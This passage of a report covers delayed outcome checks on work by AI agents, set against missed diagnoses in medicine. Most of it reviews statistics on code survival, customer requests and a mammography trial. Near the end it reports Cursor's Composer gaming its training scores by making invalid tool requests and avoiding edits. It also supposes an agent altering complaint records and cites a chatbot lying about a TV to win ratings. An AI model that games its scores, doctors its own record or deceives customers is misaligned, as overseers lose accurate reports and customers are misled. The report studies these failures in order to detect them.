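| Regional hospital records | Returns to other hospitals in the region | Returns elsewhere and deaths at home |
| Insurance claims | Returns to any hospital that bills the insurer | Patients who change insurer, deaths without medical care |
| Death registers | Deaths in any place | Strokes that patients survive, and often the true cause of death |
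| Calls to a random sample | Returns anywhere, and symptoms that never led to a visit | Patients who can't be reached, and errors that caused no symptoms |
| Statistical correction | An estimate of the missing total | Which patients are missing, and whether the assumptions hold |

Regional records or insurance claims are the best starting point for most hospitals, because patients often go to a different hospital later and these sources cover every patient at little extra cost. Liberman and Newman-Toker recommend using regional health record exchanges, or data from health systems that insure their own patients and so receive the bills from outside hospitals. But claims contain little clinical detail. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer repeated their analysis with Medicare claims, they had no ECGs or laboratory results and could not repeat the natural experiment.

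Adding a death register would catch patients who died before reaching a hospital. Death certificates are a rough guide to the cause, especially after an unexpected death at home, and they may not be available. Obermeyer and colleagues could link claims to causes of death only for 2007 and 2008, because Medicare stopped allowing it after that.

Telephone calls can reach people whom every database misses, but strokes are too rare to count this way. At the rate in the worked example, 1,000 calls would find two or three strokes. The calls would be more useful for measuring crossover. If 100 of those patients had returned to an emergency department and 25 of them had gone to a different hospital, the crossover rate would be 25 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 17 to 34 percent. Patients who have died or can't speak after a stroke can't answer, so the caller should also try relatives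 and check a death register.

A hospital could then correct its own count. Dividing the recorded excess of 25 strokes by 0.75 gives about 33, which is closer to the true 40 but still too low, because the calls measured crossover among all returning patients and the stroke patients in the example crossed over more often, 37 percent of the time.

Corrections for selective testing have the same weakness. A common method gives extra weight to tested patients who resemble the untested ones. In a simulation by Schubert and colleagues, weights based on the model's inputs did not prevent the reversed ranking. Weights based on each patient's true chance of being tested did prevent it, but that chance depended on information the model lacked, and nobody knows it exactly outside a simulation.

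*Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) adds knowledge from outside the data to a statistical model that allows for unrecorded differences between tested and untested patients. For example, an independent estimate of how common the disease is would rule out some implausible answers, but an error in that estimate would carry over into the result.

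In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard corrections can fail even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew. If doctors never test a certain kind of patient, there are no results from such patients to give extra weight to. They propose filling the gap with the experts' judgement where experts consistently agree. This may be reasonable when the experts are usually right, but it is risky in a search for missed diagnoses. If every doctor would send a certain kind of stroke patient home, the method would record all those patients as healthy.

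## Following code written by AI agents after it is accepted

A hospital can lose track of a patient who goes elsewhere, but a software project usually has a record of every change to its code. Most projects use Git, a program that stores each change, called a commit, with its author, its date and the lines it added or removed. Months after an AI agent writes a line of code, anyone with access to the repository, which holds the code and this history, can see whether the line is still there and, if not, who changed it and when.

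On GitHub, a website that hosts many open-source projects, a contributor proposes a change by opening a pull request, which contains one or more commits and a description of them. Automatic tests usually run on the code, and a maintainer may read it and ask for corrections before rejecting the pull request or merging it into the main version. If a merged change turns out badly, a developer can revert it (undo it with a new commit) or repair the faulty part and keep the rest.

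The merge is the index event because that is when someone accepts the work, as a doctor does when sending a patient home. The outcome event is a later revert, a commit that fixes a defect, or a failure in use. Failures in use matter most, but they happen on users' computers and may leave no trace in the repository, so researchers have relied mainly on later changes to the code.

### Tracing a bug fix to its origin

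The standard look-back design for software is the SZZ algorithm, named after its three inventors' initials. It starts from a commit that fixed a bug and searches for the earlier commit that introduced the bug.

Suppose an agent's pull request in March adds a line that charges customers twice for delivery, and a developer replaces the line in June. SZZ identifies the June commit as a bug fix from its message or from a linked bug report. It then uses the Git command "blame" to find the last commit that changed each line the fix removed or changed, which leads here to the March pull request.

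SZZ identifies the wrong commit if someone re-indented the file in April, because blame then points to the April commit. If the bug was a missing check and the fix only added lines, SZZ has no old line to trace. A developer may also tidy up sound code in the same commit as the fix, and SZZ will then treat that code as faulty too.

These problems are common. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites research in which blame found the right commit in 75 to 91 percent of cases. It also cites other work in which up to 15 percent of bug fixes included unrelated changes, and about a third of the bug reports in five projects had the wrong label.

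Even a perfect SZZ would have the same limitation as a look-back study of strokes. Tracing 20 percent of a project's bugs to an agent would be alarming if the agent had written 5 percent of the code, but reassuring if it had written half. The age of the code also matters, because people have had more time to find bugs in older code.

### Following merged lines forward

A look-forward study starts with all the lines that agents and people added, and follows each one from the merge until someone changes or deletes it. Researchers use survival analysis, which medical statisticians developed to study the time until a patient dies or relapses. Many lines are still unchanged when the study ends, and some of them were merged only recently. Survival analysis includes each line for as long as researchers could observe it.

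For example, suppose an agent adds 1,000 lines in several pull requests. On day 10, developers change 100 of them, which leaves 90 percent. Follow-up then ends for 300 recent lines, so 600 remain under observation. On day 30, developers change 60 of those, or 10 percent. The estimated share of lines that survive for 30 days is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. Simply counting 160 changes among 1,000 lines would give 84 percent, which is too high because nobody observed the 300 recent lines for the full 30 days. In general, the Kaplan-Meier estimate is

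*S*(*t*) = the product of (1 − *d*/*n*) over all days up to *t*

where *d* is the number of lines changed on a day and *n* is the number still unchanged and under observation just before it.

Researchers usually compare two groups using a hazard ratio. The hazard is the rate at which developers change lines that have survived so far. The ratio divides the hazard for agent lines by the hazard for human lines. If developers change 2 in every 1,000 surviving human lines on a given day, a hazard ratio of 1.5 means that they change 3 in every 1,000 surviving agent lines. A ratio below 1 means that agent lines last longer. The published ratio is an average over the whole follow-up period.

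Human code replaces the base rate as the comparison here. SPADE subtracts the patients' own later rate, but that would not work well for code, because developers often continue a piece of work after merging the first part. Rahman and colleagues looked at changes that Devin, an agent to which developers delegate whole tasks, made to its own merged code. Half came within 2.8 days of the merge, and 14 of the 20 they examined belonged to the same work as the original pull request. Frequent early changes are therefore normal even if the first version contained no mistake.

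Comparing agents' code with human code measures only the relative rate of bug fixes. A hazard ratio of 1 would mean that developers fix bugs in both at the same rate, but both could still contain many bugs.

### Bug fixes in 182 repositories

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed code in 182 open-source repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. They identified agents' commits by the names and signatures that tools such as Claude Code leave in them. They compared lines written by agents with lines written by humans in the same repository and adjusted for file type.

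| Reason for changing the line | Hazard ratio, agent to human | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any reason | 1.11 | 0.85–1.45 |
| Any correction | 1.49 | 1.05–2.12 |
| Bug fix | 1.51 | 1.06–2.16 |
| Security fix | 1.20 | 0.82–1.75 |
| Revert | 1.42 | 0.57–3.54 |

Developers and agents replaced agent code and human code at about the same overall rate, but within 180 days bug fixes had changed 4.0 percent of agent lines, compared with 2.7 percent of human lines. The difference does not show in the overall rate because most changes are unrelated to bugs. Similarly, counting all hospital admissions after dizziness visits would obscure the excess of strokes.

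The result depends on correctly identifying which commits are corrections. Xia and Miller's program used the types of file changed and the wording of the commit message, and passed unclear cases to a language model. On 100 random commits, the program agreed almost perfectly with one author's labels (kappa 0.94). But agents contributed to only about 7 percent of commits in the average repository, so the sample may have included fewer than ten of theirs, too few to show whether the program makes different mistakes with agents' commits.

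Agents made nearly half of the bug fixes to agent lines, so if they use the word "fix" more freely than people do, agent code will appear to need more fixing than it does. Rahman and colleagues found some evidence of this. Using simple keyword rules, they classed 46.9 percent of agents' changes to agent code as corrections, compared with 33.4 percent of people's. When they used language models to classify the same commits, they did not find that agents made more corrections.

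Xia and Miller also compared agents with people without relying on commit messages, by running a security scanner on the code before and after each commit. Agents introduced 1.14 times as many possible weaknesses per line as people did, and 1.51 times as many severe ones. Scanners raise false alarms, but their results don't depend on anyone noticing a bug later.

### Conflicting results from other studies

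Several other research groups have followed agent code after it was merged, and their results disagree. According to Rahman and colleagues, Popescu and colleagues studied five agents and checked whether the lines in the first commit of each pull request were still unchanged up to three weeks later. People's commits kept all their lines more often than any agent's did, though the differences were small. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for a pull request within 30 days that fixed a problem in the same file, and confirmed that each one was a fix. The odds of such a fix were 1.62 times as high after an agent's pull request as after a person's.

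That outcome is closer to evidence of an error than a changed line is, and it is consistent with Xia and Miller's result. But *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada and colleagues, 2026) found that corrections made up a smaller share of later changes to files created by agents than to files created by people. Most changes to the agents' files added or extended features. People made 83 percent of the later commits to the agents' files (1,284 of 1,543) and 93 percent of those to files created by people.

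Reverts are an ambiguous sign of mistakes, because their number can rise while the share of pull requests reverted falls. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) reports on one company as the share of its pull requests written by AI grew to about 90 percent. At the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer made 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts. At those ratios, a team that used to revert 5 of every 100 pull requests would now revert 7 of every 180, so its revert rate would fall from 5 to 3.9 percent.

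This doesn't show that the code improved. He and colleagues point out that developers may have used AI for safer changes, and that counting reverts misses many defects. Developers often repair a bug instead of reverting the whole change. The company also replaced part of its human review with automatic review while the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, so people may have had less time to find mistakes.

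### Nine choices and 88 analyses

These groups studied different agents and projects, and they also measured different things. To find out how much the measurement matters, Rahman and colleagues applied different methods to the same data. They used 2,802 merged pull requests, 1,470 by agents and 1,332 by people, from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' work on GitHub. The pull requests had added 854,139 lines to 215 repositories. All were merged before August 2025, and the researchers tracked the lines until the end of that year.

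They treated Devin separately from GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which developers supervise more closely. The table lists the nine choices, with an example of each one's effect. A hunk is a block of consecutive added lines.

| Choice | Example of its effect |
|---|---|
| Follow a line by its number or by its identity | 64.5% or 29.0% of human lines modified |
| Keep or remove copied and machine-generated files | 46.5% or 25.0% of human lines modified |
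| Count each line, pull request or hunk once | Devin's hazard ratio is 0.90, 1.19 or 1.56 |
| Count every change or only changes to the code's structure | Supervised agents' hazard ratio within repositories is 0.81 (not significant) or 0.72 (significant) |
| Classify the reason by keywords or with language models | Reasons for changing Devin's code differ from those for human code, or don't |
| Compare across all repositories or within each one | Devin's hazard ratio is 0.90 or 1.06 |
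| Treat lines as independent or group them by repository | 15 or 3 of 22 analyses show Devin's code modified sooner |
| Follow pull requests for at least 5 or at least 8 months | Devin's hazard ratio is 0.90 or 1.70 |
| Identify who made a change by author alone or by co-authors too | People made 87.7% or 83.7% of the commits that modified agent code |

Some of the choices have a right answer. If a developer inserts a line at the top of a file, every line below it gets a new number, and a program that follows line numbers may record them all as modified. When one author checked 299 lines by hand, about 36 percent of the modifications recorded this way were real, compared with about 99 percent when the program followed the lines themselves. The analysis should also exclude generated files, because a tool rewrites them wholesale. Most of the generated lines in the dataset came from one bundled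 file in a human pull request, and including it made human code look far less durable than it was.

Other choices are matters of judgement, such as whether to give equal weight to each line or to each pull request. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), an earlier paper on the same pull requests, gives a hypothetical example of 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 each add 10 lines that nobody touches. The share of human code modified is 91 percent if each line counts equally and 1 percent if each pull request does.

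A single pull request similarly affected Devin's result. It contained 36,537 lines, or 42 percent of all Devin's lines, and developers modified only 4.8 percent of those lines during the study. Leaving it out changes Devin's hazard ratio from 0.90 to 1.42, though neither figure is statistically significant. Requiring eight months of follow-up raised the ratio mainly because it removed this pull request and other early ones. The extra months made almost no difference.

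The 88 analyses combine choices about how to follow lines, which files to keep, what to count once, which changes to count, and whether to compare across or within repositories. Each comparison with each group of agents has 22 analyses. Rahman and colleagues calculated the uncertainty of each result in three ways.

| Comparison with human code | Lines treated as | Modified later | No clear difference | Modified sooner |
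|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devin, across repositories | Independent | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Devin, across repositories | Grouped by pull request | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| Devin, across repositories | Grouped by repository | 1 | 18 | 3 |
| Devin, within repositories | Grouped by repository | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| Supervised agents, across repositories | Grouped by repository | 13 | 9 | 0 |
| Supervised agents, within repositories | Grouped by repository | 11 | 10 | 1 |

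There is much less evidence than the number of lines suggests, because one commit can modify many lines. In one repository, a single commit that tidied up the code's style modified 128 of Devin's lines, which should count as one event rather than 128 independent ones. Repositories also differ widely. In one, developers modified 17 percent of the supervised agents' lines and 93 percent of the lines written by humans. In another, they modified 73 percent of the supervised agents' lines and 1 percent of the human ones.

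Clustering the standard errors by repository accounts for this by treating lines in the same repository as related. For Devin's hazard ratio of 0.90, the 95 percent interval is 0.88 to 0.91 without clustering and 0.43 to 1.89 with it. The first interval looks like strong evidence that Devin's code lasts longer than human code, but under the second, developers could be modifying it anywhere from less than half as often to nearly twice as often.

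Rahman and colleagues also shuffled the labels showing who wrote each pull request and repeated the analyses, 500 times in all. About 35 percent of the shuffles produced at least three "modified sooner" results for Devin, so the three in the real data are not evidence of a difference. But the data can't show that Devin's code lasts as long as people's either, because only 31 repositories contained both, and a comparison within them could reliably detect only a roughly threefold difference.

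The result for supervised agents is firmer. Their code lasted longer than human code in 24 of 44 analyses, and shuffling the labels rarely produced that many such results. The one analysis that showed the opposite relied on line numbers. Most of the evidence comes from Copilot, whose lines were about a third less likely to be modified than human lines in the same repositories. For Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, the intervals are all consistent with no difference.

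Choosing the follow-up period after seeing the results can also create an apparent difference. In the first week after a merge, developers and agents modified Devin's lines 1.72 times as fast as human-written lines in the same repositories, a difference that looked statistically significant. Rahman and colleagues had picked that week after looking at the curves, so they chose an early period using half of the repositories and tested it on the other half. The effect did not reappear in any of five random splits.

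### Classifying why code was changed

Rahman and colleagues classified the 5,303 commits that had modified the lines. They tested keyword rules and three language models against one author's labels for 618 of the commits. The keyword rules agreed poorly with those labels (kappa 0.38). The language models, alone or combined, reached 0.69 to 0.72, about the same as the agreement between two human raters (0.68).

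The keyword rules classified a commit with the message "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow" as a bug fix, although it only changed the style of the code. In *Will It Survive?*, an early version of the rules searched for "auth" as a sign of security work and matched it in "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to their commits. This made agent code appear to receive far more preventive maintenance than human code.

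Developers and agents appeared to change Devin's code for different reasons from human code only when the commits were classified by keyword rules. With the language models' majority vote, corrected for its known errors, bug fixes made up 24.0 percent of the commits that modified supervised agents' code, 24.4 percent for Devin's code and 23.6 percent for human code. The human labels showed a higher share of bug fixes for supervised agents' code than for human code, 28.1 percent compared with 21.1 percent. The models' labels showed a similar gap in the same commits but no gap in the rest, so the difference was probably due to chance in which commits were sampled.

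Rahman and colleagues also repeated Xia and Miller's analysis of corrections on their own data. The hazard ratio was 0.68 with labels based mainly on keywords and 1.37 with labels from language models, and neither was statistically significant. The 1.37 is close to Xia and Miller's 1.49. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' confirmed fixes also suggest that agent code needs more correction, while Sawada and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. On balance, agent code probably received somewhat more bug fixes in 2025 and early 2026, but a single careful study could overturn that conclusion.

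### Changed code that was right and unchanged code that is wrong

A modified line is weak evidence of an error. Developers change working code to add features, rename things or meet new requirements, and 18.8 percent of the line edits in Rahman and colleagues' data changed only spaces and tabs. If about a quarter of modifying commits fix a bug, a rule that flagged every modification as a sign of error would have a positive predictive value of about 25 percent. For individual lines the value could be lower, because a bug fix may also change lines that were correct.

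A faulty line may survive because nobody has run it or noticed the problem. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) scanned 1,210 merged pull requests in which agents had tried to fix bugs in Python projects. The scanner reported 48 new bugs, 23 of which were function calls with the wrong number of arguments. Such a call raises an error when it runs, but the mistake can stay hidden for years if no one uses that part of the program. Some of the 48 may be false alarms, and the study had no human-written code for comparison.

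Other mistakes do no visible damage even when the code runs. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 merged pull requests in which agents had tried to make software more efficient. Eighteen delivered the improvement by the researchers' standard, three delivered less than the agent had claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program handled inputs that the projects' tests didn't cover. A user who gets the right answer slightly too slowly is unlikely to report a bug, so many of these changes might never lead to a revert or a fix.

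Rerunning the code is like examining a patient a second time, because it can reveal errors before they have consequences. Qi and colleagues chose only changes that included tests, so the 30 were not a random sample. Still, the failures show why a low modification rate is hard to interpret. Copilot's lines may last longer because they are better, or because they are in parts of the program that developers seldom touch. Rahman and colleagues found that supervised agents' code was more often in new files and test files, which developers modify less. Their main result for these agents held after they adjusted for this, but they did not measure how often anyone ran the code.

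### How review changes the comparison

All these studies start with merged code, so the results depend on the reviewers as well as whoever wrote the code. Suppose agents and people each submit 100 pull requests, and 30 from agents and 15 from people contain a serious bug. Reviewers examine the agents' work more closely and reject 20 of the 30 faulty ones, but only 5 of the 15 from people. After merging, 10 of the agents' 80 pull requests are faulty (12.5 percent), as are 10 of the people's 95 (10.5 percent). The agents' merged code looks almost as good as the people's, even though agents submitted twice as many faulty pull requests.

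If reviewers were equally strict with both, or paid less attention to agents, the merged code would show a larger gap. Researchers can't tell which happened from the merged code alone, because rejected code is never used and so can't fail in use. This is another case of selective labels. Qi and colleagues tested 23 rejected pull requests described as making software more efficient, and 6 of them did. Merged changes did better, which suggests that rejection removed some bad ones, but the two groups were selected and tested differently.

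The evidence on how closely people review agents' code is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review than human code. Both findings could be true if more agent code skips review and the rest gets extra attention.

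Xia and Miller found that the hazard ratio for agent code, counting changes for any reason, was about 6 percent higher for each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review. Review may catch problems that developers would otherwise have to repair later. But the result was only just statistically significant, and projects that skip review may differ in many other ways. The six project characteristics in the analysis together explained only 6 percent of the variation between projects.

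People also edit agents' code before merging it. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues examined 325 merged pull requests that the dataset attributed to agents. Both an agent and a person had made substantial changes in 22 percent of them, and only a person had done so in another 6 percent. They also estimated that 5.5 percent of the pull requests in the human group showed signs of AI use that the dataset had missed. This mixing would tend to make the agent and human groups look more alike than they are.

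Review is also changing over time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that by June 2026, reviewers at the organisations it covers wrote 36 percent as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on all pull requests in early 2024. For other pull requests, the figure was 46 percent. If developers have to fix more agent code in 2026 than in 2025, the agents may have become less careful, or reviewers may have let through bugs they would previously have caught.

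## Designing delayed checks for other work by AI agents

Most work by AI agents leaves no record like Git's line-by-line history. When an agent answers a customer or corrects an invoice, the company that runs it may have a log of what the agent did, but often has nothing that connects a later complaint to that work. The company could build such a record and count later complaints the way SPADE counts strokes. This is a proposal. Most of its steps have some evidence behind them from medicine or from code, but nobody has shown that they work together in, for example, customer service.

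Some companies already make a rough delayed check. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, counts a request as resolved by its bot after 72 hours without activity, if an AI system has judged the bot's answer relevant. Its competitor Intercom explains in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a discussion on its user forum, that it bills for a resolution when the customer gets an answer and doesn't ask for further help. Both companies count a customer's silence as success. In a comment on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, one customer wrote that about 30 of 100 requests it looked at had not really been resolved. That is a single anecdote, but 72 hours can be too short to reveal a failure. For example, a customer who is waiting a week for a refund has no reason to complain by then.

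### An example with 10,000 customer requests

Suppose a company's agent closes 10,000 customer requests. To detect mistakes, the company first needs to choose a later event that would be unlikely if the agent had done the work correctly. A customer reopening a request for the same problem is better evidence than any later contact, which could be about something else. This check works best when customers can verify the result themselves, as with a change of address. It works less well for refunds, because a customer who was correctly refused may reopen the request to argue.

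The company then sets the window, here 14 days, before it looks at any results. Two weeks is long enough for a customer to notice that a password still doesn't work, but too short to catch a mistake that first appears on a monthly bill.

Customers reopen 300 of the requests within 14 days and another 250 on days 29 to 98. Those 70 days contain five periods of 14 days, so the base rate is 50 reopenings per period. These might come from customers who forget their new password two months later. The excess is

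300 − 250/5 = 250

or 2.5 percent of the requests. If customers reopen requests independently of one another, the 95 percent interval is about 215 to 285. As in the stroke measure, the company leaves a gap between the two periods, here days 15 to 28.

Contacts from the same customers about unrelated matters serve as the negative control. If there are 400 of these in the first 14 days and 2,000 on days 29 to 98, the rate is the same in both periods, so customers being more likely to make contact after a recent exchange probably doesn't explain the excess reopenings. If there are instead 600 in the first 14 days, the early rate is one and a half times the later one. The company might then expect 75 coincidental reopenings instead of 50, which would reduce the excess to 225.

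The company also needs to log which version of the agent closed each request, including the model, its instructions and its tools. Suppose the company updated the agent halfway through, so that each version closed 5,000 requests, and customers reopened 100 of the old version's requests and 200 of the new version's. If 25 of the reopenings in each group were coincidental, the excess is 1.5 percent for the old version and 3.5 percent for the new one. Without the log, the manager would see only the average of 2.5 percent.

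Finally, people have to read some of the work, including work that nobody complained about. Suppose reviewers read all 300 reopened requests and find that the agent was wrong in 200. They also read a random sample of 400 from the other 9,700 and find 12 errors, or 3 percent, which implies about 290 errors in all 9,700. Reopening therefore reveals about 200 of 490 errors, a sensitivity of 41 percent. Because the sample is small, the true sensitivity could be from about 28 to 57 percent.

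In this example, the excess of 250 is higher than the 200 errors among the reopened requests because about 50 customers came back to dispute a correct answer. The excess is also only about half the total errors. The 2.5 percent is useful for following a trend, but it shouldn't be reported as the agent's error rate.

| Step | In the example | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Pair the work with a later event | Closed request, reopened for the same problem | Dizziness and stroke; bug fixes to agents' code |
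| Fix the window | 14 days | The timing of strokes after a TIA |
| Subtract a base rate | 50 reopenings per 14 days | Strokes (studies of code use human code instead) |
| Add a negative control | Contacts about unrelated matters | Heart attacks after dizziness visits |
| Log the agent's version | Model, instructions and tools | Little so far; studies of code identify the tool from signatures in commits |
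| Review a random sample of unflagged work | 400 requests that customers did not reopen | Unflagged visits in primary care |

The count also has to include customers who come back through a different channel. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), a user of Intercom's forum notes that Intercom cancels the charge if a customer reopens the same conversation, and asks about customers who return another way. This is another case of crossover, but a company can fix it more easily than a hospital can, because its own records include its customers' telephone calls.

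### Random assignment and the MASAI trial

The comparison between the two versions could be misleading if, for example, the new version took over just before a holiday, when customers had harder problems. The company could avoid this by sending each incoming request to one of the two versions at random. Both would then get about the same mix of problems and the same number of coincidental reopenings, so the company could compare their 14-day rates without a base rate. It could compare an agent with human staff in the same way.

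The comparison has to count every request the company assigned, not only those the agent closed. An agent that passes its hardest 2,000 requests to human staff will have fewer reopenings among the other 8,000, even if it is no better than the staff at answering them.

The MASAI trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden used random assignment to study an outcome that takes years to appear. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Lancet*, January 2026) reports its main result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms (X-rays of the breast). In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read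 it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

The outcome was interval cancer, which is breast cancer that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. Like a stroke after a dizziness visit, it can indicate a missed diagnosis. The numbers of women below are from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the numbers of cancers are from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

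| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested non-inferiority, which means that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 20 percent. The interval cancer rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the trial narrowly met its standard. The result is compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more.

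The difference between 82 and 93 could easily be chance (p = 0.41), so it is weak support for Lund University's headline claim of fewer missed cancers. The stronger case for the software is that it did about as well and, according to Lund University, reduced the radiologists' reading by 44 percent.

The higher sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. The published percentages imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it. If all 76 additional cancers would otherwise have been diagnosed within two years, there should have been about 76 fewer interval cancers, but there were only 11 fewer. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. The software would therefore look better if it were judged only by the cancers found at screening than if it were judged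 by later outcomes.

An interval cancer also doesn't prove that a radiologist made a mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists could see signs of cancer in only 37 (31.1 percent). If the share was similar in Sweden, about 29 of the 93 interval cancers in the control group were visible at screening. Software that halved the number of visible cancers missed would have reduced the total only from 93 to about 78. Cancers that nobody could have seen don't bias the comparison, because they should be about equally common in both groups, but they make a real difference harder to detect.

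MASAI tested software that helps radiologists. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if the software worked alone. It is still good evidence for the design, which customer service could use with a much shorter wait. If customers reopen 3 percent of requests whether an agent or a person handles them, a trial with 10,000 requests in each group and a 20 percent margin would have about a two in three chance of establishing non-inferiority. With 20,000 in each group, the chance would be about nine in ten.

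### Agents replaced before the results arrive

MASAI's last participants joined in December 2022, and the result on interval cancers came out more than three years later. The review *Augmentation or erosion* summarises an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, which could only compare the cancers found at screening, 6.1 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without. Hospitals can wait a few years for evidence about a method they expect to use for decades, but AI agents change much faster.

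Composer, a coding model made by the software company Cursor, is an extreme case of frequent updates. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* reports that Cursor can release an improved version as often as every five hours, which would be 67 versions in 14 days. If a customer-service agent changed that often and closed 10,000 requests in those two weeks, each version would have closed about 150 and had four or five reopened, too few to tell a good version from a bad one.

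Even with monthly updates, the company may replace a version before the check on it is finished. If a version works from 1 to 31 March, the last 14-day window closes on 14 April and the last late period ends on 7 July. By then, the company may have replaced the agent four times.

The company could save most of that time by taking the base rate from earlier versions, since coincidental reopenings depend more on the customers than on the agent. It could also keep a random tenth of requests on an old version for several months as a stable comparison for each new one. Or, if 60 percent of excess reopenings have usually happened by day 3, it could estimate the total from the count on day 3. That estimate assumes that customers discover the new version's mistakes as quickly as the old one's, which would be false if the new version's wrong answers were more convincing.

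Work logged under the same version can still differ from run to run. In *ReLiveGym*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) ran agents through several weeks of recorded news, market prices and social media posts, with tasks such as raising an alert before a price moved. Among the five strongest models on each task, differences between repeated runs of the same model with the same set-up accounted for the largest share of the variation in scores. Some agents forgot their instructions or slept through whole days, and these problems could affect an entire run. A company should therefore log the run as well as the version. Like many lines of code in one repository, 1,000 requests from one long run should count as much less evidence than 1,000 from separate runs.

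Results about a retired version are still useful because the company can put things right for the customers affected, and it may learn that every version so far has mishandled the same kind of request.

### Silent errors, permanent damage and altered records

Some errors never produce an event to count. An agent might tell a customer that she isn't entitled to a refund when she is. If she believes it, she won't ask again, and the company has no financial reason to look for her. No choice of window or base rate will reveal the error. Reviewers can find such errors only through the random sample, and only if they check the answer against the company's policy and the customer's account instead of judging whether it reads well.

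Delayed checks are also unsuitable for harm that nobody can undo, such as a payment to a fraudster or the deletion of a customer's only copy of a file. Even an accurate count would arrive after the damage. An agent that can cause such harm needs a check before it acts, such as a person's approval or a delay during which someone can cancel the action. For lesser harms, the company can limit the damage by first giving a new version only 2 percent of the requests, or 200 of the 10,000. If the new version is as good as the old one, customers should reopen about 6 of these. If they reopen 20, the company can withdraw the new version with little harm done. But a trial this small gives almost no information about rare disasters. If none occurs in 200 requests, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent.

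A doctor who misses a stroke has little influence over whether the patient's later admission enters the database. An agent may have much more influence over its own record, especially if its developers train it on the outcomes they count. Jackson and colleagues give two examples from Composer, Cursor's coding model. Cursor had been discarding any training example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then never received a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling and changed the scoring.

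A customer-service agent could do something similar if it classified the customers' later messages. If it labelled 100 of the 300 reopenings as new problems, the excess would fall from 250 to 150, and the agent would seem to have improved by 40 percent. The negative control would help detect this, because contacts about unrelated matters would rise from 400 to 500 in the first 14 days but stay at 400 later. It would not help if the agent talked customers out of complaining or closed their new messages without recording them. The company should keep the record of later contacts where the agent can't change it, have someone else classify them, and watch how often the agent refuses a request or hands it over.

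### Training on later consequences

Developers could also use later outcomes to train a model as well as check its work. In the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) points out that RLHF relies heavily on immediate judgements of individual responses, which leave out delayed and cumulative consequences.

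*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that immediate ratings can reward a model for misleading people. Suppose a customer wants an 8K television, but the shop has none. A chatbot that falsely says one of the shop's televisions is 8K may get a better rating than a chatbot that tells the truth, because the customer rates the conversation before the television arrives.

In their notation, *U* is how well things turn out for the user, and *s* is the true state of the world, such as whether the television has an 8K screen. Simplified, the two kinds of rating are

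immediate rating = average of *U* over the states *s* that the user believes in after the conversation

hindsight rating = average of *U* over the states *s* that a separate world model predicts

The chatbot can raise the immediate rating by changing what the user believes, but this can't raise the hindsight rating as long as the world model makes its prediction without seeing what the chatbot said. The prediction may still be wrong for other reasons.

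Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) does this without waiting for real outcomes. A language model plays a customer who talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy. A world model then simulates what the customer finds out afterwards. The simulated customer judges which of two conversations was better only after seeing these outcomes. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 such comparisons for training in each of three settings: shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

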